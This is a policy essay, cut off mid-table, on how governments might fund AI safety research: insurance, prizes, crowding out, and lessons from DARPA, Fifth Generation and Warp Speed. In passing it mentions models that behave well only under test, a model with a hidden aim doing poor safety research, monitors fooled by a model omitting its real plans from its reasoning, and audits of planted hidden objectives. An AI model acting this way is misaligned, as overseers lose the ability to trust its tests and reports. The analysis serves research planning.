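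The scheme also rewards cheating. A developer that passes its £4 million through four friendly organisations gets £16 million for the project. Because there are so few frontier developers, they could also easily agree to back one another's projects. Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against fraud and collusion, and that researchers should test it further.

### Compulsory insurance

In 2024, Trout proposed charging developers in advance for the risk of a catastrophe that would cost more than they could pay in damages. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover the cost of a disaster.

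If experts thought a run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £20 billion of damage, the fee might be £20 million. Research that halved the risk would save the developer £10 million on every similar run, giving it a reason to pay for research that protects strangers. The fees could help finance the matching fund.

To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. It would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted. In theory, this makes answering honestly the best strategy, as long as people expect most of the others to be honest. Developers would still want low fees, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. But a survey can't reveal what nobody knows. An estimate of one in 100 implies a fee of £200 million, and an estimate of one in 10,000 implies £2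 million.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for a private version in which the law would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that they own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

Trout lists safety research among the ways that insurers reduce losses. An insurer shared by several developers would have more reason to pay for it than any one of them. Suppose a £30 million study would prevent £10 million of expected claims at each of five developers. None of the five would pay for it alone, but their shared insurer would avoid £50 million in expected claims. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would pay for it alone either.

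Insurers don't always behave so usefully. As Trout acknowledges, some have set premiums too low in order to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking, and companies may take less care once they are insured. Limits on cover also distort the choice of research. An insurer whose policy pays at most £1 billion saves nothing if a study cuts a disaster's damage from £20 billion to £2 billion.

### Who loses when the research fails?

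The table shows who would bear the cost of a £10 million research project that produced nothing useful.

| How the project is financed | Researchers and their investors | AI companies | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nothing | Nothing | £10m |
| Prize or purchase commitment | £10m | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% tax credit | Nothing | £7m | £3m |
| Quadratic matching, with five equal contributors | Nothing | £2m | £8m |
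| Research by a jointly owned insurer | Nothing | £10m, through premiums | Nothing |

The table assumes that outside researchers enter the prize, but an AI company could also enter and would bear the loss itself. Grants can also shift a little of the risk to researchers. According to the AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project normally pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. The researchers risk about a month's costs at a time, but the public still pays for a method that fails after honest work.

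### What can a government specify and check?

A prize or purchase commitment works only if the funder can describe the result in advance and recognise it afterwards. Contests make the checking harder because each additional entry is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. Suppose 100 teams enter bad monitors that each miss 3% of escapes, and a monitor qualifies by catching 100 out of 100. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one qualifies is more than 99%. Requiring monitors to catch 300 out of 300 would reduce that chance to about 1%.

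A longer test doesn't help with models that can recognise tests. A prize for a training method that stops models from cheating could go to a team whose model behaves well only when tested. The team might not have intended this, having simply tried 500 versions of the method and kept the one with the best score, without knowing why it scored well. A larger prize would encourage teams to try more versions, which makes such a false success more likely.

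A government could pay half the prize when a method passes and the rest two years later, if independent teams have found no way to break it by then. This would catch some methods that only appeared to work. But small teams would find it harder to raise money, and the models might be out of date before the second payment.

When nobody can write a good test, a funder can ask experts to judge. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, to be paid when a diverse panel agrees with high certainty that someone has solved it. However, Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps. A reader of Delaney's post suggested spending $1 billion on rewards for whoever had most helped things to go well in each of ten years, with ten successive juries judging every year in hindsight. Later juries would know more, but a start-up would find it hard to borrow against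 a reward that depends on a future jury. The funder would also have to choose the jurors, a task much like choosing grant reviewers.

One commenter on the LessWrong essay objected that many alignment problems have no robust measure of success, and that where one exists, AI systems may already be able to do the research by themselves. The author replied that prizes suit problems with a clear end point and no known route to it, but only some AI safety problems fit that description.

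| Safety problem | A result that a government could pay for | Can it specify and check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying how a data centre is used | A device that lets the centre serve customers but not train models | Yes, engineers can write a detailed specification and try to defeat the device |
| Proving that software has a stated property | A proof that a computer can check | Yes, but only for the property stated |
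| Monitoring AI agents | A weak model that catches a stronger one's harmful actions, within a set computing budget | Mostly, though a new model may find new ways past it |
| Finding hidden behaviour | Correct answers about models in which testers have planted it | Yes for planted behaviour, with no guarantee for behaviour that arose by accident |
| Resisting misuse | A model that experts fail to break in a set number of hours | Partly, since later attackers may be better |
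| Explaining how models work in general | None agreed | No |
| Aligning models more capable than today's | None agreed | No |

Delaney thinks verification of computing is the most promising subject for prizes. There is already a small example for hidden behaviour, a $50,000 contest to find the secret trigger that the organisers planted in a model. Delaney is more cautious about prizes for particular approaches to interpretability, because the field may have moved on within a year.

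Kremer and colleagues intended purchase commitments to supplement direct research funding, and combining the two makes sense for AI safety too. A government could use pull funding for verification devices and monitors. For general interpretability and alignment research, it would have to choose which researchers to fund and pay them before anyone knew whether they would succeed.

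## Does public money add research that companies would not do?

A government that pays for safety research may be paying for work that a company would have done anyway. Additionality is the research that takes place only because of the public money, and crowding out is the fall in private spending that public spending causes. If companies respond to a public programme by doing less of their own research, the programme could fund excellent studies without increasing the total amount of research.

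### How public money replaces private money

In the earlier worked example, a company that kept a fifth of the benefit of its safety research stopped spending at £16 million. Now suppose a government pays a university £10 million to do some of that research and publish it. The company can use the results for free, so it stops after spending only £6 million of its own. The total is still £16 million, but taxpayers now pay £10 million that the company's shareholders would otherwise have paid.

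A bigger programme does add research, because the company can't cut its spending below zero.

| Public spending | Company's own spending | Total | Research added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £16m | £16m | – |
| £10m | £6m | £16m | None |
| £30m | None | £30m | £14m |
| £100m | None | £100m | £84m |

On these assumptions, a small grant for something companies already fund adds almost no research, while most of a large grant pays for additional research. But this applies only when the public research replaces the company's own. If no company would have paid for a study, £10 million of public money adds £10 million of research.

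Public research can also "crowd in" private research, meaning that it makes companies' own research more productive and so leads them to do more. Suppose the government spends its £10 million on shared test environments that double what the company gains from its own research. The company's benefit from spending £x million rises from 8√x to 16√x. Another £1 million then brings it £8/√x million, so it keeps spending until that return falls to £1 million, at x = 64. Total research spending rises from £16 million to £74 million.

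Public and private projects may need the same people even when the projects are different. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that American federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence. It calculated that estimates which ignore this could overstate the effect of public research spending by 30% to 50%. If only 100 people can design a good test for hidden aims, and a public institute hires 20 of them by offering more money, it has mostly moved research from one employer to another. It adds something if the 20 do more useful work in their new jobs, or if the higher pay eventually draws others into the field.

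### Evidence from other industries

Simply comparing companies that got public money with companies that didn't would be misleading, just as a simple comparison would have been in Kantor and Whalley's study of NASA. The better studies therefore look for cases where who got the money was close to random.

Sabrina Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found a case of public money adding research in the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how far down the list the money went. Howell compared companies just above the cut-off with companies just below it. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and its chance of earning revenue. The effects were strongest for companies that were short of money. The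 second-stage grants, of about $1 million, did much less.

In 2000, Scott Wallsten estimated that grants from the wider American programme that includes these ones replaced companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell's comparison of companies that narrowly won grants with those that narrowly missed them is more convincing, but she measured investment, patents and revenue instead of research budgets, so both could be right. Frontier AI companies have little trouble raising money, so Howell's result is a better argument for funding a four-person start-up that builds monitors for AI systems than for giving OpenAI a grant.

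*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studies medical research grants from the American National Institutes of Health. Expert committees score applications on many diseases together, but each institute pays for the best-scoring applications on its own diseases. A diabetes project can therefore win with a score that would have failed for a cancer project, so the money that reaches a research area depends partly on luck. The paper uses this element of luck to estimate the effect of funding, and finds that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

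Americans for Responsible Innovation uses the National Institutes of Health as its example of public funding that increased patenting without crowding out private investment. Patent counts are better evidence of increased patenting than of sustained private investment, since a company that builds on free public science might patent more while spending less on its own research. Still, the result is encouraging for basic alignment research. A study of why models cheat could help a company that would never have paid for it, possibly with a problem the researchers didn't have in mind.

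In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first circulated in 2019, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared private research spending across industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and across companies in France. They used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on an industry's prospects. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by about 5%. The extra money paid for more research staff as well as higher salaries.

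When 10% more public defence research leads companies to do 5% more of their own, public money is crowding in private money, but those percentages don't apply to AI. In an industry where the government pays for £20 million of research and companies pay for £80 million, the extra public research costs £2 million and the extra private research is worth £4 million. If the government pays £10 million and companies pay £1,000 million, the same percentages imply that £1 million of public money brings in £50 million of private money, which is hard to believe. Defence ministries also buy the weapons that result from their research, which gives companies a reason to invest alongside them. Governments that fund alignment research usually don't promise to buy the results.

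The chip industry is the best-known case of companies cutting their own research when they receive public money. In 1987, 14 American chip-makers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to help them compete with Japan, and the federal government contributed about $100 million a year. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, compared the members with other American chip companies before and after 1987. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, three times the government's contribution.

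Irwin and Klenow thought the members were probably sharing results instead of each paying for the same experiments. If so, SEMATECH may have been a success, because the industry learned as much for less money. But that would also have given the members good reason to pay for the consortium themselves, as they did after federal funding ended in the mid-1990s. Irwin and Klenow's comparison is weaker than Howell's, because the members were mostly large companies that had chosen to join.

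A public consortium of frontier AI companies could have the same effect. If five companies are each spending £10 million on the same way of testing monitors, a shared project could do the work once and save them £40 million. Safety would benefit if they spent the savings on other safety research, but they may prefer to spend them on more powerful models. A government could make its contribution conditional on members maintaining their own safety spending, although it would need to see their accounts to check.

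### Does public money change what researchers try?

Even when public money doesn't increase the total amount of research, it may shift research towards ideas that companies consider too risky. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues tested this for AI in general in *Innovation Policies and Inventors’ Productivity*. They followed AI inventors in 42 countries and compared those whose governments had adopted national AI policies with those whose governments had not, or had not yet. They measured novelty by how closely each patent's text resembled that of other AI patents of the time.

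After a policy began, inventors filed more of the unusual patents. These were more likely than ordinary patents to become breakthroughs, but also more likely never to be cited. The inventors' total patents and average citations fell relative to the comparison group, then started to recover after about three years. In the American data, AI patents that acknowledged government funding were also more novel than others, but most did not lead to breakthroughs.

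A sceptic could call this evidence that governments fund bad ideas, while Liu and colleagues see it as the downside of exploring. A three-year delay is awkward for AI safety because a method that suits today's models may be out of date by then. The policies also combined grants with fellowships, computing and regulation, so the study can't isolate the effect of research money. Patents are a poor record of alignment research because researchers mostly publish it without patenting it.

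Liu and colleagues also cite estimates relevant to the worked example. In one, the return on research is about 60% for society and 15% for the company that pays. This suggests that companies in general keep about a quarter of the benefit, close to the fifth in the example. In another, a tax credit that cuts the cost of research by 10% increases companies' research by at least 10% in the long run.

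That response is weaker than the one in the example, where an 80% subsidy raised research from £16 million to £400 million. If the amount of research is inversely proportional to its price, the same subsidy raises it only fivefold, to £80 million. The company would pay £16 million of this, the same as before, and the government would pay £64 million. Every public pound would add a pound of research, but the total would be far below the best level. The estimate comes from much smaller changes in price, so it is not a reliable guide to the effect of an 80% subsidy.

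### What AI companies publish and neglect

None of these studies measures AI safety research, and company safety budgets are mostly private, but published papers give some idea of what companies do without public money. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted each into one category.

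| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 |
| Working out what happens inside a model (mechanistic interpretability) | 19 |
| Reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models unlearn dangerous skills | 2 |
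| Models deliberately made to misbehave, for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

It isn't surprising that companies published most about human feedback, since it also makes chatbots more helpful. The count leaves out unpublished research, so Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They identified three subjects on which companies had published little and had no growing reason to do more: models made to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They did not include control, although companies had published no papers on it. Companies have a commercial reason to work on control because it could let them safely use models they don't fully trust.

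Research on how models reach their outputs, known as interpretability, was the second most common subject of the companies' safety papers. CSIS gave it as an example of work that companies will neglect, which is a common argument for public funding. Interpretability received only about 2% of the AI money in the National Science Foundation grants from 2018 to 2022 that the Federation of American Scientists sampled. The two figures cover mostly different years, and one is a share of safety papers while the other is a share of all AI grant money, but they suggest that companies were not leaving the subject to the government.

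CSIS could still be right that companies do too little interpretability research, since 19 papers in two and a half years is not many. Delaney and colleagues also point out that academics are well placed to do this research, because much of it doesn't require the largest models. Anthropic has a large interpretability team, so a funder should probably ask applicants what they would study that Anthropic would not.

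The list of neglected subjects soon went out of date. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers and others published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which they trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect this kind of research. If a government had read their list and started a five-year programme on misbehaving models in late 2024, it would soon have had a much richer competitor.

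Such a programme would have had some value, because outsiders may build harder tests than a company sets for itself. But public money for this work will add little unless the researchers can examine the models' parameters and training data. The three teams with that access found the model's hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

### When AI systems do the research

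Companies may soon be able to do much more safety research at very little cost. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its work with AI agents that carry out alignment research. If such agents work well, they will change which public grants add research that companies would not do.

Suppose an experiment needs £50,000 of a researcher's time, and an AI agent can do it for £500 of computing. A set of 100 experiments that used to need a £5 million grant programme would then cost an AI company £50,000. If the results are useful to the company, it will probably run the experiments itself. It also gets to use its newest models first, so its agents may be better than those a university can rent.

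Agents are best suited to problems that a computer can score, because they can try thousands of variations and keep the best. Public funders would then have more reason to pay for research without a reliable score, such as studying whether models that behave well in tests also behave well elsewhere. They would also have more reason to pay for independent checks, because a model with a hidden aim might do a poor job of researching how to detect hidden aims, and a company that used the same model to review the work could miss the problem. An independent team could repeat a sample of the experiments with a different company's model and have people read the results.

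Automation could also help public researchers. With AI agents, a university team of five might do the work of 50 if it could afford the computing. In that case, a government would add more research by buying computing time than by paying salaries. It would have to make sure the agents' findings were reliable, since running more experiments also produces more false successes.

### How much would the research have to achieve?

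Nobody can say how much risk a given programme would remove. Break-even analysis instead calculates how much risk the programme would have to remove to be worth its cost, and analysts then judge whether that is plausible. In October 2025, RAND published a report that applies this reasoning to different ways of preventing and responding to AI risks. The discussion site Society Speaks (2026) carries a one-sentence summary of a study that uses break-even analysis to assess whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under a range of assumptions about risks, benefits and costs.

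If there is a 5% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $50 billion. A $10 billion investment would pay for itself if it removed a fifth of that risk. In general, an investment breaks even when the share of the risk it removes equals its cost divided by the expected loss.

| Chance of disaster | Cost of disaster | Expected loss | Share that $10bn must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
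| 20% | $1tn | $200bn | 5% |
| 5% | $1tn | $50bn | 20% |
| 1% | $1tn | $10bn | 100% |
| 1% | $10tn | $100bn | 10% |
| 5% | $100bn | $5bn | Cannot break even |

The method shows what each side has to believe about the risk, but not which side is right. Someone who puts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1% should reject the investment unless it would remove the risk completely or has other benefits, while at 20% they should accept even a rather ineffective programme.

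Frequent AI accidents could also add up to large losses. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects such accidents to become a normal part of life, and cites scenarios in which a single incident costs anything from millions of dollars to billions or more. If ten incidents a year cost $1 billion each, the losses would reach $100 billion over a decade, and a $10 billion programme would break even by preventing one in ten. But Jackson also argues that companies that manage AI risks well will gain an advantage over those that don't. If he is right, companies will pay for some of this prevention themselves, so a large benefit doesn't by itself show that public money is needed.

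The calculation should also include crowding out. Suppose $10 billion of new research would remove 30% of the $50 billion expected loss, a benefit of $15 billion. If companies respond by cutting their own safety research by $5 billion, total research rises by only $5 billion. If that removes half as much risk, the benefit falls to $7.5 billion, less than taxpayers paid. The programme could still be worthwhile for the country as a whole, because the companies now have $5 billion to spend on something else. It would be less worthwhile if they spent the money on more powerful models that added to the risk.

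Stanford economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. Based on people's everyday choices about danger, economists estimate that Americans would give up more than a year's GDP per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. If the danger from AI is about that large and falls within the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no value. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion, some 90 times what CSIS counts as federal non-defence spending on AI research.

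Jones's model supports large total spending on safety research, but it doesn't imply that the government should pay for all of it or that researchers could use that much money well. According to Stanford GSB (2026), Jones has suggested funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that AI companies rely on. The tax might limit one harm from crowding out, which is that a company could cut its own safety research because the government was paying for it, then spend the savings on chips for a bigger model. The tax would make those chips more expensive.

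### The strongest claims to public money

Independent testing is the strongest candidate for research that companies would not do themselves. OpenAI could spend ten times as much on testing its own models and still not produce an independent result. The same goes for replicating a company's safety studies, especially when the company would prefer not to publish what a replication might find. Companies might test less if a public institute is also testing, so the institute should ask for the companies' test results before it starts.

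The case for publicly funding research on how different companies' agents behave together is almost as strong. No company has its rivals' unreleased models, and each would gain only part of the benefit of preventing an accident involving several companies' agents. A public laboratory with access to all the models could run experiments that no company can run alone.

Howell's results suggest that small teams also have a good claim to public money, particularly for a first grant that lets them build something and show that it works. Basic research whose benefits are far off, such as designing systems that can be proved safe, has a good claim too, though the chance of failure is high. Interpretability and control are harder to judge because companies already work on both, so grants in those areas should go to questions or methods that companies have avoided.

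The case for public funding is weakest for training from human feedback, content filters and making coding agents more reliable. Customers pay for all three, so a modest public grant could easily leave the total amount of research unchanged.

A safety funder could use Howell's method to estimate how much research its grants add. It would record how reviewers ranked applicants, then check three years later whether those who narrowly missed a grant had done the research anyway. This would work better than just asking companies, which have an incentive to say that they would do nothing without a grant. A programme of 60 grants has too few near misses for a precise estimate, but funders in several countries could combine their records.

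## How earlier public programmes chose among technical approaches

Governments can fund a great deal of additional research and still choose an approach that doesn't work. Sceptics of directed programmes expect this to happen often. Governments have often had to choose before anyone knew which approach would succeed, so past programmes offer some evidence. Two of the best-known cases were attempts to build intelligent computers, and two were in medicine.

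### Japan's bet on logic

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. A central institute called ICOT ran it with staff from Japanese electronics companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

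The planners of the Fifth Generation project made their main technical choice at the start. They expected future computing to depend on drawing conclusions from stored knowledge, so they adopted logic programming, as ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* explains. In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. For example, the computer can conclude that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother from the facts that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yumi's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A hard problem may take millions of such steps, so the engineers also designed machines in which many processors worked at once.

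ICOT left room to learn. It divided the ten years into three stages, wrote the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the previous one, and let the budget depend on results. However, it took logic programming for granted at every stage. A review could lead to better logic machines, but was unlikely to lead anyone to ask whether Japan should be building them.

By 1992 the engineers had parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system to run them, and trial programs for legal reasoning and genetics. ICOT reported that these machines solved problems dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. That is good evidence that the parallel software worked, but not that customers would prefer the machines to ordinary computers, and few did. Ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime. When the project ended, the ministry gave the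 software away. Most later progress in AI came from systems that learn from data, which had little place in the plan.

Assessments of Japan's Fifth Generation project differ according to what the evaluators measured. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, though as a specialist in automated reasoning he already shared the project's central assumption. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its main effect outside Japan was on how governments organised research, since European companies and universities had previously had very little contact. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of the rival American programme, Roland and Shiman (2002) accept that the project strengthened Japanese computing, but add that America's lead in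 AI and software engineering grew over the same decade.

### Three machines for the American military

DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to create machine intelligence. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what they made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress would pay only for something it could picture. Cooper prevailed, and the plan promised a driverless land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a battle.

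These three applications then shaped the research targets. The plan called for speech recognition with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* traces many such targets to what the applications would need.

The land vehicle needed vision software that could turn camera data into a picture of the road and its surroundings. The software never did this reliably, and DARPA cancelled the vehicle. The science was further off than hoped. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the first team whose driverless vehicle could finish a desert course within ten hours. The best vehicle travelled 7.5 miles, according to DARPA (2014). Five vehicles finished a similar course a year later, about two decades after work on the original vehicle began.

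The pilot's assistant came closer to success. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led the work and paid half the development costs, hoping it would help them win a much larger contract for a new fighter. In a 1988 simulation, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, rewrote the mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flying. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers. Those computers arrived, but the project ended in the early 1990s without producing a system for combat aircraft.

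Battle management worked best, giving the navy two useful "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA later added a logistics planner, which reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. That figure came from people with a stake in it, and Roland and Shiman repeat the claim without endorsing it.

In 1983 expert systems and computer vision looked like the most promising parts of AI. Roland and Shiman call them the greatest disappointments, while speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their targets. This supports the sceptics, because well-informed officials had ranked the technologies badly. But DARPA had also funded the less fashionable ones, so it still had successes when the favourites failed.

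The historians' main criticism is that the parts never fitted together. A pilot's assistant needed several expert systems, a small fast computer and speech software that worked in a noisy cockpit, but its managers had no authority over the people developing them. If a system needs five new components and each has an independent 70% chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 17% (0.7⁵).

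Stephen Squires, who ran the work on computer design, was more careful. He gave new ideas small sums, increased the funding as a design showed good results, and preferred to change one component of a machine at a time. Intel built a series of prototypes this way. Researchers liked one of them, the Delta, so much that they raised money for a larger version. DARPA added $9.3 million only after these users had put in their own money, which was better evidence of the machine's value than a speed test.

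Squires was right about the approach, since large computers now routinely use thousands of processors at once. His choice of firms was less successful. Critics complained that DARPA favoured Intel and a start-up called Thinking Machines, which filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Congressional auditors found that DARPA had invested too much in hardware while the software was still too primitive to use it well.

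Nobody announced that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had failed. As machine intelligence came to look less attainable, DARPA moved towards building faster computers, and Congress didn't ask what had happened to the original goal. Roland and Shiman think Congress should require a review after any programme on this scale.

### A cure for cancer by 1976

The National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed in 1971, authorised about $1.6 billion for its first three years. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, had claimed that the country was "so close to a cure" and lacked only will, money and planning. Other cancer scientists thought the basic knowledge was missing, as Spiegelman's remark about Newton's laws suggests.

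A programme without that knowledge can choose a line of research by backing the best lead available. Researchers knew that viruses caused tumours in chickens and mice, so looking for viruses behind human cancers was reasonable, though viruses turned out to cause only a minority of them. Critics cited by Henrekson and colleagues say that researchers looking for viral causes captured a large share of the budget. In 1974 an outside committee led by the biologist Norton Zinder objected that some scientists who helped award the virus programme's contracts also received them.

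The tumour virus research that officials backed mostly failed as a route to a cure, but it led to one of the most important discoveries in the field and helped to explain what a cure would have to deal with. In 1976 Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and their colleagues reported that the cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Researchers then began to look for damaged versions of such genes in patients' own cells.

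In 1992, 68 scientists declared that the campaign had not stopped the growth in cancer cases or deaths. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, had just peaked, and it fell by about a third over the next three decades. An evaluation in 1976, or even in 1992, would have missed this decline. The campaign doesn't deserve all the credit, because much of the fall came from people giving up smoking, which fits the view of those who had wanted more work on prevention. Henrekson and colleagues report that the National Cancer Institute's budget rose from $3.3 billion in 2000 to $5.1 billion in 2010, while prevention's share fell from 11% to 7%. Spending on prevention was therefore about $360 million in both years.

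### Six vaccines at once

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It wanted 300 million doses of Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

Officials looked for vaccines that had good early data, could enter large trials by November 2020, and could be produced at a scale of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. They also wanted variety, so they considered four "platforms", or ways of making a vaccine, and supported two vaccines on each of three platforms. The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines used messenger RNA, genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. According to GAO, this platform and one of the other two had never been used in a licensed vaccine. Officials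 included the third, which was well established, in case the newer ones failed.

To save time, companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, so a failed vaccine would have left them with unusable doses. The government carried much of that financial risk, but it paid companies in different ways. It gave Moderna money for development and promised to buy Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine. Merck and its partner IAVI received development money from a separate federal agency and stopped developing their vaccine when it didn't work well enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*.

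Officials could rely on clear trial results instead of judging for themselves which vaccine was best. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill with Covid, compared with 8 in a vaccinated group of almost the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). Regulators authorised it and Moderna's in December 2020. They later authorised two more of the six, but the vaccines from AstraZeneca and from Sanofi and GSK were never used in America. Production was slower than planned, and companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

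Backing several vaccines was cheap compared with the cost of delay. If a month's delay costs a country $100 billion, a $2 billion vaccine project is worth adding even if it has only a 2% chance of ending the pandemic a month sooner.

Warp Speed's structure also made success easier than Strategic Computing's did, because Warp Speed needed only one of its six vaccines to work, while Strategic Computing's pilot's assistant needed all of its parts to work.

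Although the vaccines used different platforms, all six taught the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, the spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, all six would probably have failed. An alignment funder can take the same risk without noticing. Ten teams might build different monitors that all rely on an AI model's written reasoning, and every one would fail if the model learned to leave its real plans out of that reasoning.

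### The ARPA model, step by step

Another approach is to let one well-informed person choose for a limited time, as DARPA does. Cheney and Van Atta note in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* that DARPA's reputation has led others to try to adopt its methods. The Good Science Project singles out the independence of DARPA's programme managers and the agency's close relationship with the people who will use the results.

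Suppose an agency of this kind wants better ways to monitor AI agents. It hires a specialist from a university or a company for about four years. She spends the first few months visiting laboratories to learn what is holding the field back, then proposes a programme to the agency's director. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions that managers still have to answer when they propose a programme. They include what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new, who would care if it succeeded, what it would cost, and which tests along the way would show whether it was working.

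If the director agrees, the manager invites proposals. Reviewers score them, but she chooses the teams and can overrule the scores. The contracts include milestones. She visits the teams, changes their targets when she learns something, and ends projects that fall behind. Before the programme finishes, she tries to find a user for the result, such as a government department or a company. She then leaves the agency, and her successor brings different ideas.

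A funder with £40 million might give eight teams £1 million each in the first year, the best four £3 million each in the second, and the best two £10 million each after that. Half the money would then go to teams with two years of results. An equal split would give every team £5 million, including those that had already failed. Squires's system of increasing grants at DARPA followed much the same principle. This approach depends on good early tests, because a misleading one would direct most of the money to the wrong teams.

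The fixed term keeps managers from defending a failing project for twenty years, but it also interrupts long programmes. Five people ran DARPA's main computing office between 1983 and 1991. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted long.

### What evaluations of ARPA-E found

Much of DARPA's reputation rests on famous successes. ARPA-E, its energy counterpart, first funded in 2009, offers better evidence because researchers have been able to compare its projects with others.

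Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2018) studied the agency's internal records for *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*. They found that its managers tended to prefer proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A committee that ranks proposals by average score would often reject these. If five reviewers give one proposal 7 out of 10 each, and give another 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4, the first has the higher average (7.0 to 6.6), but the second may be the better choice for an agency that wants a few large successes.

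The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (2017) reviewed the agency's early years in *An Assessment of ARPA-E*. About half of the agency's projects had led to published papers, a quarter had attracted further funding and 13% had obtained patents. The reviewers found no sign that the agency was failing, and thought it was too early to expect a transformation of the energy system. The percentages are hard to interpret because they don't show what the same researchers would have achieved with an ordinary grant.

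*Patenting and Business Outcomes for Cleantech Startups Funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2020), by Goldstein and three colleagues, compares 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, companies with other government funding, and similar clean-energy start-ups. The ARPA-E companies went on to patent at about twice the rate of similar clean-energy start-ups, and they did better as businesses than the rejected applicants. But they were no more likely than similar clean-energy start-ups to raise venture capital, survive, be acquired, or go public.

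The higher patenting may partly reflect selection, because ARPA-E's managers were looking for inventive companies, which might have patented a lot without the grant. Even if the grants caused the extra patents, the reason might have been the money and not the way ARPA-E managed it. To separate the two, an agency would have to give similar applicants the same sum and randomly assign them to an active manager or an ordinary grant. The study also included only 25 ARPA-E companies, so it could have missed a moderate effect on business success.

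For AI safety, the business results are the more worrying ones. An ARPA-style programme might produce an inventive monitor that no company adopts.

### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Programme | How mature was the science? | How many approaches stayed alive? | Who could stop a failing line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Enough for logic machines, too little for general reasoning | One main approach | The ministry and ICOT, though their reviews kept to logic programming |
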